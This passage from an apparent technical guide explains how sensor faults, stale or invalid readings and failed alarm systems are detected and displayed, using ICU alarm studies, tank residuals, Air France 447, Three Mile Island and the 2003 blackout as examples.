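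Using only the ten seconds before each alarm, the network scored 85.1 on the contest's formula, compared with 80.1 for the best earlier real-time method on the same collection. It kept 96% of the true alarms, and 74% of the alarms it kept were true. Deliberately removing the finger pulse signal lowered the score by 4.9 points, and replacing it with random noise lowered it by 6.4. For blood pressure, the drops were 1.3 and 5.0 points. These figures come from a single run, but in both cases a bad signal that the network treated as valid lowered the score more than a missing one.

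Blood pressure was available in only 36% of those recordings, compared with 91% for the finger pulse. Measuring it continuously requires a catheter in an artery, which carries risks, so hospitals cannot add this check for every patient.

Designers must also decide how to combine two signals. Suppose each detects 90% of real events and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. An alarm that requires both signals catches 81% of real events and sounds for 1% of harmless ones, while an alarm that needs only one catches 99% and sounds for 19%. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on connected medical devices, tested a simple monitor on recorded alarms. The monitor sounded for 52% of the false stopped-heart alarms when it used the ECG alone, and for 4.5% when the pulse signal had to agree. However, requiring agreement means that anyone who tampers with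 the pulse signal can block a true alarm, and a faulty pulse sensor could do the same.

A program can also leave doubtful alarms for a person to decide. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) applied this approach to the same 5,037 alarms. They set the program so that, with 95% confidence, no more than 5% of the alarms it silenced would be real. On test data, it silenced 74.8% of the false alarms and 1.5% of the true ones. The guarantee assumes that alarms are independent, but many of them came from the same recordings. Adding a separate estimate of the reliability of each set of signals did not improve the results.

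### Predicting one reading from the others

When no other sensor can confirm a reading, a model can calculate what it should be. The difference is called the residual:

*r* = *y* − *ŷ*

Here *y* is the reading and *ŷ* is the predicted value. Noise and small model errors keep the residual from being exactly zero, so the operator sets a threshold *τ* and investigates when |*r*| > *τ*. *Sensor Fault Detection and Isolation in Autonomous Nonlinear Systems* (Cao, Niazi and colleagues, 2023) calculates the threshold from the largest expected noise and the largest error the model makes on data without faults. A less accurate model therefore needs a higher threshold, which lets larger faults go unnoticed.

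For a tank, the model is simple: the liquid that flows in must either flow out or stay in the tank. If the tank has a floor area *A*, the level should change over a time Δ*t* by

Predicted change = (inflow − outflow) × Δ*t* / *A*

Suppose a tank has a floor of 100 square metres, and its meters record 20 cubic metres flowing in and nothing flowing out. The level should rise by 20 centimetres. If the level transmitter shows a rise of 17 centimetres, the residual is −3 centimetres. The transmitter may be reading low, the inflow meter may be reading high, the outflow meter may be missing some flow, or the tank may be leaking.

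Comparing the residual's sign at different stages of operation can distinguish some of these explanations, but a single residual cannot. The table assumes one fault at a time, no outflow during filling, and no inflow during emptying.

| Cause | Residual when idle | Residual when filling | Residual when emptying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow meter reads 5% high | 0 | − | 0 |
| Outflow meter reads 5% low | 0 | 0 | − |
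| Level transmitter frozen | 0 | − | + |
| Level transmitter drifting down | − | − | − |
| Leak | − | − | − |

The two meter faults and the frozen transmitter each produce a distinct pattern, but a leak and a transmitter that drifts steadily downwards produce the same one. Over a long period, the size of the residual might distinguish them, because a leak slows as the level falls and stops once the liquid is below the hole. A second level transmitter would distinguish them much sooner, since both transmitters would show a leak but only one would show the drift. A second transmitter would not distinguish a leak from evaporation, which was the difficulty with tank C-111 at Hanford, because the level really falls in both cases.

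### A second piece of evidence for the tank

The operator can also check the flows without using the suspect transmitter. If the tank has a float switch at a fixed height, the total inflow should equal the total outflow between any two moments when the liquid is exactly at the switch. If the meters record more liquid going in than coming out, some liquid is missing or a meter is wrong.

Assume that an imbalance appears in 90% of leaks. Assume that it also appears in 5% of transmitter faults, because a meter happens to be slightly off at the same time. Multiplying these shares by the earlier probabilities of a low reading gives:

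- Low reading and imbalance because of a leak: 0.0095 × 0.90 = 0.00855
- Low reading and imbalance because of a fault: 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.003
- Probability of a leak, given both: 0.00855 / 0.01155 ≈ 0.74

The imbalance raises the probability of a leak from about 14% to about 74%. Of the 695 tanks in 10,000 with a low reading, about 116 also have an imbalance, and about 86 of those are leaking. If the meters balance, the probability falls to 1.6%. The check is informative because an imbalance is 18 times as common during leaks as during transmitter faults.

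Multiplying these probabilities assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once the cause is known. Among tanks with a faulty transmitter, for example, those with a low reading must be no more likely than the others to have an imbalance. This assumption may not hold if the transmitter and the meters share electronics. If a damaged circuit board affected both, so that 30% of the faults with a low reading also produced an imbalance, the probability of a leak would be only 32%.

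The calculation also leaves out other causes, such as the unlogged transfers that lowered the earlier figure to about 8%. If those transfers bypass the meters and 90% of them produce an imbalance, finding an imbalance raises the probability of a leak only to 15%. Checking the flows helps rule out a bad transmitter, but it does little to distinguish a leak from an unmetered transfer.

### Tracing a fault through several sensors

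In a plant with many related sensors, one bad reading can make good ones look wrong when a model uses it to predict them. Cao and colleagues warn that the sensor with the largest residual is not necessarily the faulty one, so they look at how fast each residual changes. A sudden fault produces a spike in the residual of the sensor where it occurs, but a slow drift produces little or no spike.

Ibargüengoytia and colleagues look for faulty sensors with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend directly on which others, together with the probabilities that link them. Their simplified gas turbine has four sensors. Power is linked to temperature and pressure, and temperature is also linked to fuel flow. A program predicts each sensor's reading from the sensors directly linked to it, and flags the sensor if its actual reading disagrees with the prediction.

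Suppose somebody cuts the wires of the temperature sensor. The program flags temperature, and it also flags power and fuel, because it used the bad temperature to predict them. Pressure passes because its prediction depends only on power. The program then looks up the flagged set in a table:

| Faulty sensor | Sensors that the program flags |
|---|---|
| Power | Power, temperature, pressure |
| Temperature | Temperature, power, fuel |
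| Pressure | Pressure, power |
| Fuel | Fuel, temperature |

Each single fault produces a different set of flags, so the program can identify it without duplicate sensors. Combinations of faults are harder to identify. When the temperature sensor is faulty, a faulty fuel sensor adds no new flags, so the program cannot tell whether the fuel sensor has failed too. If it flags all four, at least two sensors are faulty, but several pairs would give the same result.

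The method assumes that a sensor fault always disturbs every prediction that uses the bad reading, and that two errors never cancel out. A small error may not disturb them all. A more serious limitation is that the table contains only sensor faults. If fuel leaks out between the meter and the combustion chamber, the fuel reading is too high for the temperature, although both sensors are right. The program flags fuel and temperature, and the table attributes this pattern to a faulty fuel sensor. An operator who trusts the table would replace a good meter and leave the leak in place. To avoid this, designers need to include plant failures among the possible causes and add a measurement that distinguishes them from sensor faults.

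### When wear makes the model wrong

A model of a healthy machine becomes less accurate as the machine ages. Pourbabaee, Meskin and Khorasani (2015), in *Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Identification Using Multiple Model-based Hybrid Kalman Filter*, studied this problem by comparing a simulated jet engine's sensor readings with a model's predictions for the same flight conditions. As the turbine erodes and dirt builds up in the compressor, the engine's temperatures, pressures and speeds move away from those predictions. The growing differences, called residuals, cause false alarms even though every sensor is sound.

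Pourbabaee and colleagues update the engine model after a certain number of flights to account for wear. A separate program uses recorded data to estimate how far the efficiency and air flow of the compressor and turbine have declined, and these estimates become the new baseline. This works because wear is slow compared with a sudden sensor fault. The program has to stop estimating when a fault occurs, or the bad readings will distort its estimate of wear.

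It is difficult to stop the updates in time when the sensor drifts slowly. Suppose engine wear raises a temperature by one degree a month, and the alarm sounds when the residual exceeds five degrees. Without updates, wear causes a false alarm in the sixth month. Monthly updates prevent this by keeping the residual within one degree. But they also keep it within one degree if the engine is sound and the sensor drifts by one degree a month. After a year, the sensor is 12 degrees out, and no alarm has sounded to alert anyone that the updates should stop.

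An engine with several sensors is less exposed to this error than the example suggests. Wear in a compressor changes several temperatures and pressures together, and a drift in one sensor does not match that pattern exactly. But some of the drift can still be mistaken for wear, especially if there are few sensors. Periodic comparison with a reference outside the model would reveal the rest. The reference could be a newly calibrated thermometer for an engine, or an anchor set (a collection of examples with fixed human scores) for an AI judge.

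Pourbabaee and colleagues also tested their method with errors in the estimated wear, and reported that it gave fewer false alarms than the other methods they compared. These tests were simulations, so the researchers knew the engine's true condition and chose which sensors failed, while maintenance staff have to infer both from the same readings.

### When the sensors fail together

In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several supposedly independent sensors fail together. Even a small proportion of such failures can cancel much of the benefit of duplicate sensors. In the example with three level transmitters, independent faults made two or more of them wrong 0.08% of the time. If 5% of each transmitter's faults come from something that affects all three, such as a lightning strike or a mistake in the calibration procedure, these shared faults add another 0.08% and roughly double the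 chance of a wrong majority. With five transmitters, independent faults would produce a wrong majority less than 0.005% of the time, but shared faults would still add 0.08%.

Sensors of different designs, with separate power supplies and separate maintenance, share fewer causes of failure. They also cost more to buy and maintain, and they help only if they work, which the separate high-level switch at Buncefield did not.

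Air France Flight 447 had three independent airspeed systems, but ice disturbed all of them within seconds. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when it fell into the Atlantic, killing all 216 passengers and 12 crew. The Flight Safety Foundation recounts that ice crystals obstructed the pitot probes and that the flight control system rejected their data, as its designers intended. The speeds from two of the probes began to fall at about 2:10:04, and the third followed about 3 seconds later. The airspeed on the captain's display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost the automatic protection that normally prevents a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift.

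Agreement between two probes is weak evidence that they are right when ice may have affected both. Accident investigators examined 13 earlier cases of unreliable airspeed on similar aircraft. In two of them, the crew switched the autopilot back on while two airspeed readings agreed but were both wrong. The A330's flight control computers also react if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second. This check does not depend on a majority, so it can catch a sudden error even if it affects all the probes at once.

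Comparing different kinds of measurement could have provided stronger evidence. At 35,000 feet, a probe blockage that reduces the indicated speed from 272 knots to 97 also makes the outside air appear 23 degrees warmer. It makes a 30-knot headwind look like a 249-knot tailwind, because the aircraft's motion sensors still measure ground speed correctly. A sudden wind change of that size is far less likely than a blocked probe. Pilots have little time for such calculations in an emergency, but a computer could make the comparison continuously.

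The stall warning used different sensors, which measure the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the aircraft. But the angle that triggered the warning still depended on the measured airspeed. Soon after the ice formed, all three airspeed readings were probably too low, which raised that angle to about 10 degrees and cut the early warnings short.

The computers also treated the angle of attack as invalid, and stopped the stall warning, when all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. The designers wanted to prevent spurious warnings, because the sensors need enough airflow to give a proper reading. But measured speeds can also fall that low in a stall. After the autopilot disconnected, the co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed above 37,000 feet and stalled. Two of the three speed readings had recovered by then, but as the stall deepened, the measured speeds fell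 below 60 knots again and the warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled.

When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings sometimes became valid and the warning sounded again. On at least two occasions, he appears to have reacted by raising the nose, which made the stall worse but stopped the warning, because the rule for rejecting bad data discarded the readings again. Every valid angle recorded from then until the end of the flight was at least 35 degrees.

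A low speed reading was a poor test of whether to trust the angle sensors, because a blocked probe and a deep stall can both produce one. Designers who add a validity check therefore need to work out what the readings would be during the failure that the alarm is meant to detect. The investigators suggested that it might be better to keep a stall warning working even when speed measurements are disrupted. Designers would then need another way to identify harmless slow airflow, such as a landing-gear switch that detects when the aircraft is on the ground.

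## Reporting the condition of the instruments separately

If a screen shows a tank level of 0.00 metres, the tank may be empty, the transmitter may have lost power, or the program behind the screen may print a zero whenever no reading arrives. A display therefore needs to show both the reading and whether the operator can rely on it.

Five conditions need different marks on the screen, because each supports a different conclusion about the tank.

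| Condition | Example | What the operator knows about the level |
|---|---|---|
| True zero | The transmitter works and the tank is empty | It is zero |
| Missing value | A digger has cut the cable | Nothing |
| Frozen value | The connection failed at 3.05 and the screen still shows the 3.05 level | What it was at 3.05 |
| Value outside the sensor's range | The liquid has risen past the top of the transmitter's span | It is at least as high as the top of the span |
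| Substituted estimate | An engineer typed in 6 metres while a technician replaces the transmitter | Whatever the engineer knew |

An out-of-range mark can be more useful than a number. At Texas City, the screen showed a falling level while the tower was overfilled, and the words "above range" would have been a better guide.

Many older transmitters send both the measurement and the instrument's condition along one pair of wires, as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. An empty tank produces 4 milliamps and a broken wire produces none, so operators can distinguish the two. NAMUR, an association of companies that use process-control equipment, built on this in its recommendation NE 43. Beckhoff's *NAMUR basic information* explains that a current outside the recommended limits counts as a fault, not a measurement. The current does not show whether a bad converter, a damaged wire or a lost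 power supply caused the fault.

### Four signals from the device

Digital transmitters test themselves and can report dozens of separate faults. A later NAMUR recommendation, NE 107, sorts them into four signals. According to NAMUR's *NE 107 has been revised*, the recommendation covers only sensors and actuators (the devices that move valves and other equipment). The descriptions below follow OPC Foundation's *5.1.8 DeviceHealth property*, part of a standard for exchanging industrial data, and the colours come from Process Technology Online's *More efficient maintenance of field devices*. The last column suggests how to divide the work.

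| Signal | What has happened | Is the reading valid? | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (red) | The device or something attached to it has malfunctioned | No | The operator uses another measurement and maintenance repairs the device |
| Function check (orange) | Somebody is testing or reconfiguring the device, or has entered a substitute value | Not for now | The technician finishes and restores normal operation |
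| Out of specification (yellow) | The device is working outside its specified range, or its self-tests show a deviation | Doubtful | The operator compares other readings, and maintenance looks for the cause |
| Maintenance required (blue) | The device is nearly worn out, or deposits are building up | Yes | Maintenance plans the work |

There are only four signals because operators and technicians need different amounts of detail. *Things to know about NAMUR NE 107*, by the instrument manufacturer Endress+Hauser, explains that the operator sees the same four symbols for every make of device, while a technician can open the full diagnosis. It also describes two obstacles. Many self-testing devices still send only the old analogue current, so their diagnoses never leave the device, and in some plants with digital connections the staff do not know how to look up the diagnoses.

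The yellow signal is the hardest to assign to one group. ODVA (2022), an industrial networking organisation, gives the example of a "Partly filled" diagnosis, shown on the screen as S862, where S stands for out of specification. The display also shows a remedy for maintenance staff. But if a pipe that should be full is only partly full, the pump may have failed or liquid may be escaping upstream. A technician who treats S862 only as an instrument problem could miss a real loss.

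### Quality codes that travel with the reading

A warning from the device is useful only if it reaches the operator's screen. OPC UA, the data-exchange standard that includes those device definitions, attaches a status code to every value. OPC Foundation's *7.11.5 StatusCode assigned to a value* defines three levels: Good, Uncertain (doubtful for a stated reason) and Bad (unusable). A program must check the level before it uses the value. If the sender has no known value, it must send an explicit blank, which prevents a missing value from turning into a zero.

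More detailed codes separate the remaining conditions. OPC Foundation's *7.3 Data Access status codes* classifies a value left over from before a lost connection as Uncertain, with a code for "last usable value". A value beyond the range set for it is also Uncertain, and extra bits show which limit it reached. OPC Foundation's *6.8.1.1 Condensed Status restricted to NE 107* assigns Bad to values from a device in the failure or function-check state, and Uncertain to values from a device that is out of specification.

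A Good code does not always mean that the value is a checked measurement. A sender that does not support status codes must label everything Good, and Cognite's *Reference*, which documents an industrial data platform, treats a missing code as Good, so nothing may have checked the value in either case. OPC UA also has a Good code for a number that somebody typed in after disconnecting the input, and a program that checks only whether the code is Good cannot distinguish that number from a measurement.

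OPC UA has no general code for a stale reading, so the receiving program has to compare timestamps. But after a connection fails, the server's timestamp shows when the server last checked the connection, and the time when the value was last known to be true is no longer available. A display that prints this timestamp beside the level could make an hour-old reading look new. WinCC OA's *Quality Flags* notes that older versions of the standard can label a last known value Bad, whereas OPC UA labels it Uncertain, so a plant that mixes the two may discard a stale reading on one screen and show it on another.

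Discarding bad data can also hide a fault. Cognite's platform leaves Bad points out of its responses by default, and usually treats Uncertain ones as Bad. A chart that joins the points on either side of the gap then looks continuous, and an average over ten tanks becomes an average over nine. Likewise, if a level alarm does nothing when it receives a Bad value, the operator loses the alarm without knowing it. The stall warning on Air France 447 stopped in this way. It is safer to replace the alarm with a notice that it is unavailable.

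None of these codes covers a fault that the device cannot detect. A gauge that sticks at a plausible level, like the one at Buncefield, could keep sending that level with a fresh timestamp and a Good code. Only a comparison with another measurement would expose it.

### Technical and physiological alarms

The international standard for alarms on hospital equipment, IEC 60601-1-8, similarly separates physiological alarm conditions, which arise from the patient, from technical ones, which arise from the equipment or the alarm system. Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical-device rules, gives cardiac arrest and low blood oxygen as physiological examples. A detached electrode or a failing battery would be technical.

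A stopped heart and a loose electrode can both produce a flat heart trace. Many monitors also measure the electrical contact between electrode and skin. If contact is lost, the monitor can show "electrode off" instead of announcing a cardiac arrest. The nurse reattaches the electrode, and an equipment engineer deals with faults that persist.

A technical alarm can be urgent. BSI's *Medical electrical equipment general requirements for basic safety and essential performance* defines priorities by urgency but does not assign one to any particular alarm, so manufacturers and hospitals have to decide how urgently a monitor should signal a lost electrode. For a patient with an unstable heart rhythm, an hour without monitoring is dangerous. A patient who collapses or has a seizure may also pull an electrode off, in which case the technical alarm is the first sign of a physiological event. A nurse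 who hears a technical alarm still has to look at the patient.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania relied on a control panel light that showed the command sent to a relief valve rather than the valve's position. According to the official US inquiry, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), pumps stopped just after 4 a.m., pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and the valve opened to let out steam and water. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. The light showed that the power that opened the valve had gone off, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut.

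The relief valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, the cooling system lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its capacity, through the valve and a drainage line that the operators were using. They could have stopped the flow through the relief valve at any time by closing a backup valve.

According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the utility installed the light after the relief valve stuck open a year before the accident. The light was meant to help operators detect that failure, but it showed only whether the valve had been signaled to close, not whether it had closed.

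A better display would show the command and the valve's position separately, with the position coming from a switch that the valve operates. An alarm would sound if the command is "close" but the switch still registers "open" after the valve's normal travel time. The switch can stick too, so it helps to also measure the valve's effect, such as flow or temperature in the pipe beyond it.

Three Mile Island had a temperature sensor on that pipe. One emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve, and another told operators to shut the backup valve at 130°F. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time and kept the pipe hot. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, had seen about 198°F in the logs and remembered readings just over 200°F. He recalled readings of around 230°F on the morning of the accident, which he attributed to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. The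 recorded temperatures reached 285°F. Because the leak was tolerated, readings near 200°F had come to look ordinary, as had the high-level alarm at Texas City.

Another instrument misled the operators although it was working properly. They judged how much water the system held from the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor that controls its pressure. As water in the reactor turned to steam, the bubbles pushed liquid into the pressuriser, raising its level while the total amount of water fell. So the operators cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. A Good code on the level reading would have been correct, because the reading was accurate and the operators drew the wrong conclusion from it. Falling pressure combined with a steady coolant temperature should have alerted them to the loss of water.

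At 1.50 that afternoon, hydrogen exploded inside the containment building. A chart recorded a pressure rise of 28 pounds per square inch, and people in the control room heard a thud. Michael Ross, an operations supervisor, examined the chart within a minute or two, and later testified that staff had dismissed the spike as "possibly instrument malfunction". They attributed the thud to a slamming ventilation damper. Each explanation was plausible alone, but accepting both meant assuming that an instrument fault and a slamming damper had coincided. Nobody recognised the explosion until late the next day.

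People also accepted a false reading that day. An air sample from the nearby town of Goldsboro appeared to contain radioactive iodine, and a state official mentioned it at a press conference, though he said it posed no threat to health. A more sensitive analysis later found no radioactive iodine in the sample.

Better indicators would not have removed every cause of the accident. The inquiry also blamed poor training and confusing procedures. More than 100 alarms sounded in the early stages, and several instruments went off their scales. The printer that listed alarms fell more than two hours behind, so even accurate entries could come too late to help operators decide what to do next.

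### The blackout of August 2003

Operators at Three Mile Island had too many signals, but those at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped receiving alarms on 14 August 2003 when the company's alarm software stopped working. Nobody in the control room realised it had stopped. The times below come from the official report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*.

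| Time | Event | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives, and the alarm software stalls soon afterwards | Nobody is aware of the failure |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility, AEP, calls about a line that tripped and reconnected at 14:27 | Operators have no alarm or record of the trip |
| 14:41 | The main server fails and the stalled software moves to the backup | An automatic page goes to the computer staff only |
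| 14:54 | The backup server fails | Another page goes to the computer staff only |
| 15:05 | A high-voltage line touches a tree and trips | No alarm |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, and diagnostics show every expected process running | Alarms remain frozen |
| 15:19 | AEP confirms the 14:27 trip | An operator replies that there have been no alarms, so he sees no problem |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more high-voltage lines trip | No alarm |
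| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that nothing seems to be updating | This is the first clear evidence that an operator has recognised the fault |
| 16:06 | A further line trips and starts the wider collapse | |

The control room worked without alarms for 88 minutes before anyone there is known to have recognised the problem. An operator noted the 14:14 loss of alarms in a log, but investigators could not establish when the operator wrote the entry.

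The measurements were mostly sound. The alarm program had stuck while processing one alarm, and new data piled up behind it, but the rest of the system generally kept collecting valid readings and sending them to neighbouring organisations. If the operators had known about the failure, they could have searched the screens by hand, though slowly. Instead, they treated the absence of alarms as evidence against what callers told them.

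The screens and chart recorders also provided clues. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds. Paper kept moving through the chart recorders, but the pens drew flat lines at the last valid value. The investigators found no sign that anyone noticed the charts. AEP also doubted its own instruments, and at 15:20 it decided to treat data from a fault recorder as a "fluke".

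The regional grid coordinator, MISO, had lost a different safeguard. Its software for estimating the state of the network produced a bad result at about 12:15. The software normally ran automatically every five minutes, and an analyst switched this off while he found the cause. He obtained good results by hand, but forgot to switch the automatic runs back on and went to lunch. At about 14:40, staff discovered that they were still off.

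The blackout left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. Working alarms might have prevented it. The investigators' simulations indicated that disconnecting some customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have prevented the line failure at 16:06. But FirstEnergy's operators had no simulator training for emergencies and did not disconnect customers even after they realised they were in trouble. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the North American body responsible for grid reliability, declined to name the failed alarm processor as a cause and attributed the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations.

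### Finding out that a monitor has stopped

Silence is more suspicious when alarms normally arrive often. If a control room receives one every 15 minutes on average, at random times, the chance of 88 quiet minutes is e^(−88/15), or about 0.3%, and a program could reasonably raise an alarm about such a gap. If the room receives one alarm a day, the chance is 94%, so the silence is almost no evidence of a fault. Systems that rarely raise alarms therefore need a deliberate check that the monitor is working.

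| Check | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Each reading carries the time of measurement, and the display marks it as stale when it gets too old | A stuck sensor that sends the same value with a new time, or a wrong clock |
| Heartbeat | The monitor sends a regular signal, and a separate receiver raises an alarm if the signal stops | A monitor that keeps sending the signal after its alarm function has stalled |
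| Watchdog | A timer raises an alarm or restarts the program unless the program resets it after each round of work | A program that completes its rounds using old data, or a timer that fails along with the program |
| End-to-end test | Somebody introduces a known abnormal value at the sensor and confirms that the alarm appears in the control room | Failures between tests, and any fault that the test value does not trigger |

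At FirstEnergy, a heartbeat from the main server would probably have continued until 14:41, 27 minutes after the last alarm. It would have resumed at 15:08, when the server was running again but the alarms were still frozen. A watchdog that the program reset only after processing an alarm would have timed out soon after 14:14. If the system had generated a test alarm every five minutes, one would have been missing by about 14:20, about 45 minutes before the first of the three lines went out. Missing test alarms would also have shown that the 15:08 restart had not fixed the problem, which the computer staff could have learned by asking an operator whether alarms were arriving.

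NERC's standard *TOP-010-1(i)* now requires grid operators in North America to have evidence of a monitor that notifies control-room staff when the alarm processor fails. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives heartbeats and watchdogs as examples, and advises designing the monitor so that it keeps working when the alarm processor stalls. FirstEnergy's backup server was not independent in this way. It took over the alarm processor in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later.

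A heartbeat can also raise false alarms, because networks lose messages. Suppose a monitor sends a heartbeat every ten seconds and the network loses 1% of them at random. An alarm that sounds after a single missed heartbeat would go off falsely about 86 times a day. Waiting for three misses in a row reduces this to about once every four months and delays detection by only about 20 seconds. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so the designer may need to wait longer.

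The interval between end-to-end tests matters most, because a monitor that fails without warning stays out of action, on average, for half that interval. If it fails once every two years and staff test it monthly, it is out of action about 2% of the time, not counting repair time. Daily testing reduces that to 0.07%. Where the test starts also matters, because feeding a false current into a level transmitter's cable tests the wiring, the software and the alarm, but not the part that touches the liquid.

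Tests can introduce faults. Two days before the accident at Three Mile Island, staff had closed two emergency water valves for a routine pump test. Both valves were shut when the accident began, and one likely explanation is that nobody had reopened them. The operators at first missed the two lights that showed the valves were shut, one of which was behind a maintenance tag. They opened the valves after eight minutes, and the delay had no significant effect on the outcome. A test is complete only when someone has confirmed that everything is back in its normal state, including any alarm or automatic program that staff switched off.

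### Who should receive an instrument alarm

Operators who already receive too many alarms may object, with good reason, to more alarms about the instruments. Har-El's *A.1 General guidance*, which reproduces notes to the medical alarm standard, warns that many operators respond to excess alarms by disabling the system or setting limits so extreme that the alarm can hardly sound.

Instrument faults need not add much to the alarm load, though. At the 20% yearly fault rate assumed earlier for the tank transmitter, a plant with 1,000 transmitters would have about 200 faults a year, or four a week. The load grows when one fault produces many messages. If a failed network card makes 200 readings Bad at once, operators need a single message about the card and a mark on each affected reading. Otherwise the fault sets off an alarm flood, in which messages arrive faster than operators can handle them.

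Most of the remaining messages can go to maintenance staff. According to PROFIBUS, an organisation for industrial communication standards, NE 107 is based on a division of labour in which operators watch whether readings are available and valid, while maintenance staff look after the devices. A transmitter that is wearing out but still accurate should be listed in the maintenance queue without sounding an alarm in the control room. A failed transmitter should generate a repair order and put a visible mark on the operator's reading, even if no alarm sounds.

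That mark is essential because reporting a fault only to technicians can leave operators unaware of it. FirstEnergy's automatic pages reached its computer staff at 14:41 and 14:54, but the staff did not tell the control room. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* found that the company had no procedures to keep operators continually aware of the state of their monitoring tools.

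Loss of a measurement should count as an urgent operating alarm when something dangerous could happen before anyone restores the measurement or finds a substitute. For a tank that is filling, the available time is

Time to overflow = remaining height × floor area / inflow

Suppose the level transmitter fails when a tank with a floor of 100 square metres is one metre from full. At an inflow of 20 cubic metres an hour, the tank takes five hours to fill, which is enough time to send someone with a dipstick, but at 200 it takes only 30 minutes. At the higher inflow, the alarm has to sound at once if a repair takes two hours, so that the operator can stop the flow or use another measurement. If the tank is idle and a separate leak check is working, the repair can probably wait until morning. The fault's priority therefore has to change with what the plant is doing, and software can set it from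 the pump's status and the last reliable level reading.

The urgency of a sensor fault also depends on how many sensors remain. If one of three transmitters fails, a prompt repair is usually enough, but the loss of a second may need an immediate response, even though the last one still appears normal.

Failure of the alarm system is always urgent for operators because it removes every other warning at once. Operators also need a say in the repair. After FirstEnergy's operators learned of the fault at 15:42, they discussed a complete restart with the computer staff. Only a complete restart would have brought the alarms back, but they decided against it because the grid was already precarious and they would have had even less information during the restart.

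## Choosing when alarms sound, what they say and how many arrive

Three settings determine when an alarm sounds. The threshold is the reading that triggers it, the deadband is how far the reading must move back before it stops, and the delay is how long the reading must stay past the threshold before it sounds. Together they remove most false alarms caused by random noise. They do little about false alarms from a faulty sensor, so the operator also needs to know roughly how likely the alarm is to be right and have enough time to check it.

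### Thresholds, deadbands and delays

Suppose a tank's high-level alarm has a threshold of 6.00 metres, and the liquid stands at about that height with ripples of 2 centimetres. Without a deadband, the alarm starts and stops with every ripple. With a deadband of 10 centimetres, it starts at 6.00 metres and stops only when the reading drops below 5.90. In general, if *y* is the reading, a high alarm with threshold *L* and deadband *h* starts when *y* ≥ *L* and clears when *y* < *L* − *h*. Too wide a deadband can hide a second event. If the level falls to 5.95 metres and then rises again, no new alarm sounds because the first is still on.

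Delaying an alarm keeps brief spikes from setting it off. Suppose noise alone pushes a reading past the threshold in 2% of samples, and the transmitter sends a sample every ten seconds. An alarm that reacts to a single crossing would sound falsely about 170 times a day. If it requires three crossings in a row, the chance for any given triple is 0.02³, or 8 in a million, which gives about one false alarm every two weeks. This requirement delays the alarm by two sampling intervals, or 20 seconds.

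That calculation assumes each sample is independent of the one before, but a wave in a tank can last through several samples. If half of all crossings are followed by another in the next sample, the chance that three given consecutive samples are all crossings becomes 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5,000 in a million. Sampling more often to shorten the delay raises this chance further, because samples taken closer together are more alike.

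The delay is also longer than 20 seconds when the real loss is small. If a slight overfill pushes the reading past the threshold in only 60% of samples, an alarm that needs one crossing sounds after an average of 1.7 samples, and an alarm that needs three in a row sounds after an average of nine.

The filter does not prevent errors from a stuck or drifting sensor. If a transmitter sticks above the threshold, every sample exceeds it, so three in a row are certain and the filter only delays the false alarm by 20 seconds. Readings from a transmitter that drifts upwards exceed the threshold occasionally, then more often, then always, just as they would if the level were slowly rising. A transmitter stuck below the threshold never triggers the alarm, whatever the delay setting.

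Designers also have to set alarm levels that give operators time to finish responding before the situation escalates, as HSE, the British safety regulator, advises. If a tank with a floor of 100 square metres fills at 200 cubic metres an hour, the liquid rises 3.3 centimetres a minute. An operator who needs 15 minutes to check the reading and stop the flow needs the alarm to sound at least 50 centimetres below the overflow, plus 3.3 centimetres for each minute of delay. Some losses happen too fast for any threshold to help. For example, a very cold liquid can make a steel pipe brittle within seconds, so only an automatic shutdown can protect the pipe.

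An earlier threshold gives more time but more false alarms, and false alarms may also make people check when the system is silent. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications on the verification*, showed 72 students a blurry grid of digits for one second and asked whether it contained a 3. An imperfect automatic cue also gave an answer, and students could give up two points to look again before making a decision on which ten points depended. Among students who thought they were screening for cancer, those with a cue prone to false alarms often looked again after both "target" and "no target". Students with the same cue and points who thought they were sorting tissue types looked again much less. With a cue prone to misses, students mainly re-checked "no target". But the difference between the cues in which answers students re-checked was not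 statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for choosing one threshold over another.

### Graded alarms

A graded alarm, which researchers call a likelihood alarm, uses two or more thresholds to show how likely a real loss is. For example, a reading just past the lowest threshold might trigger a yellow warning, while a reading well past it might trigger a red alarm.

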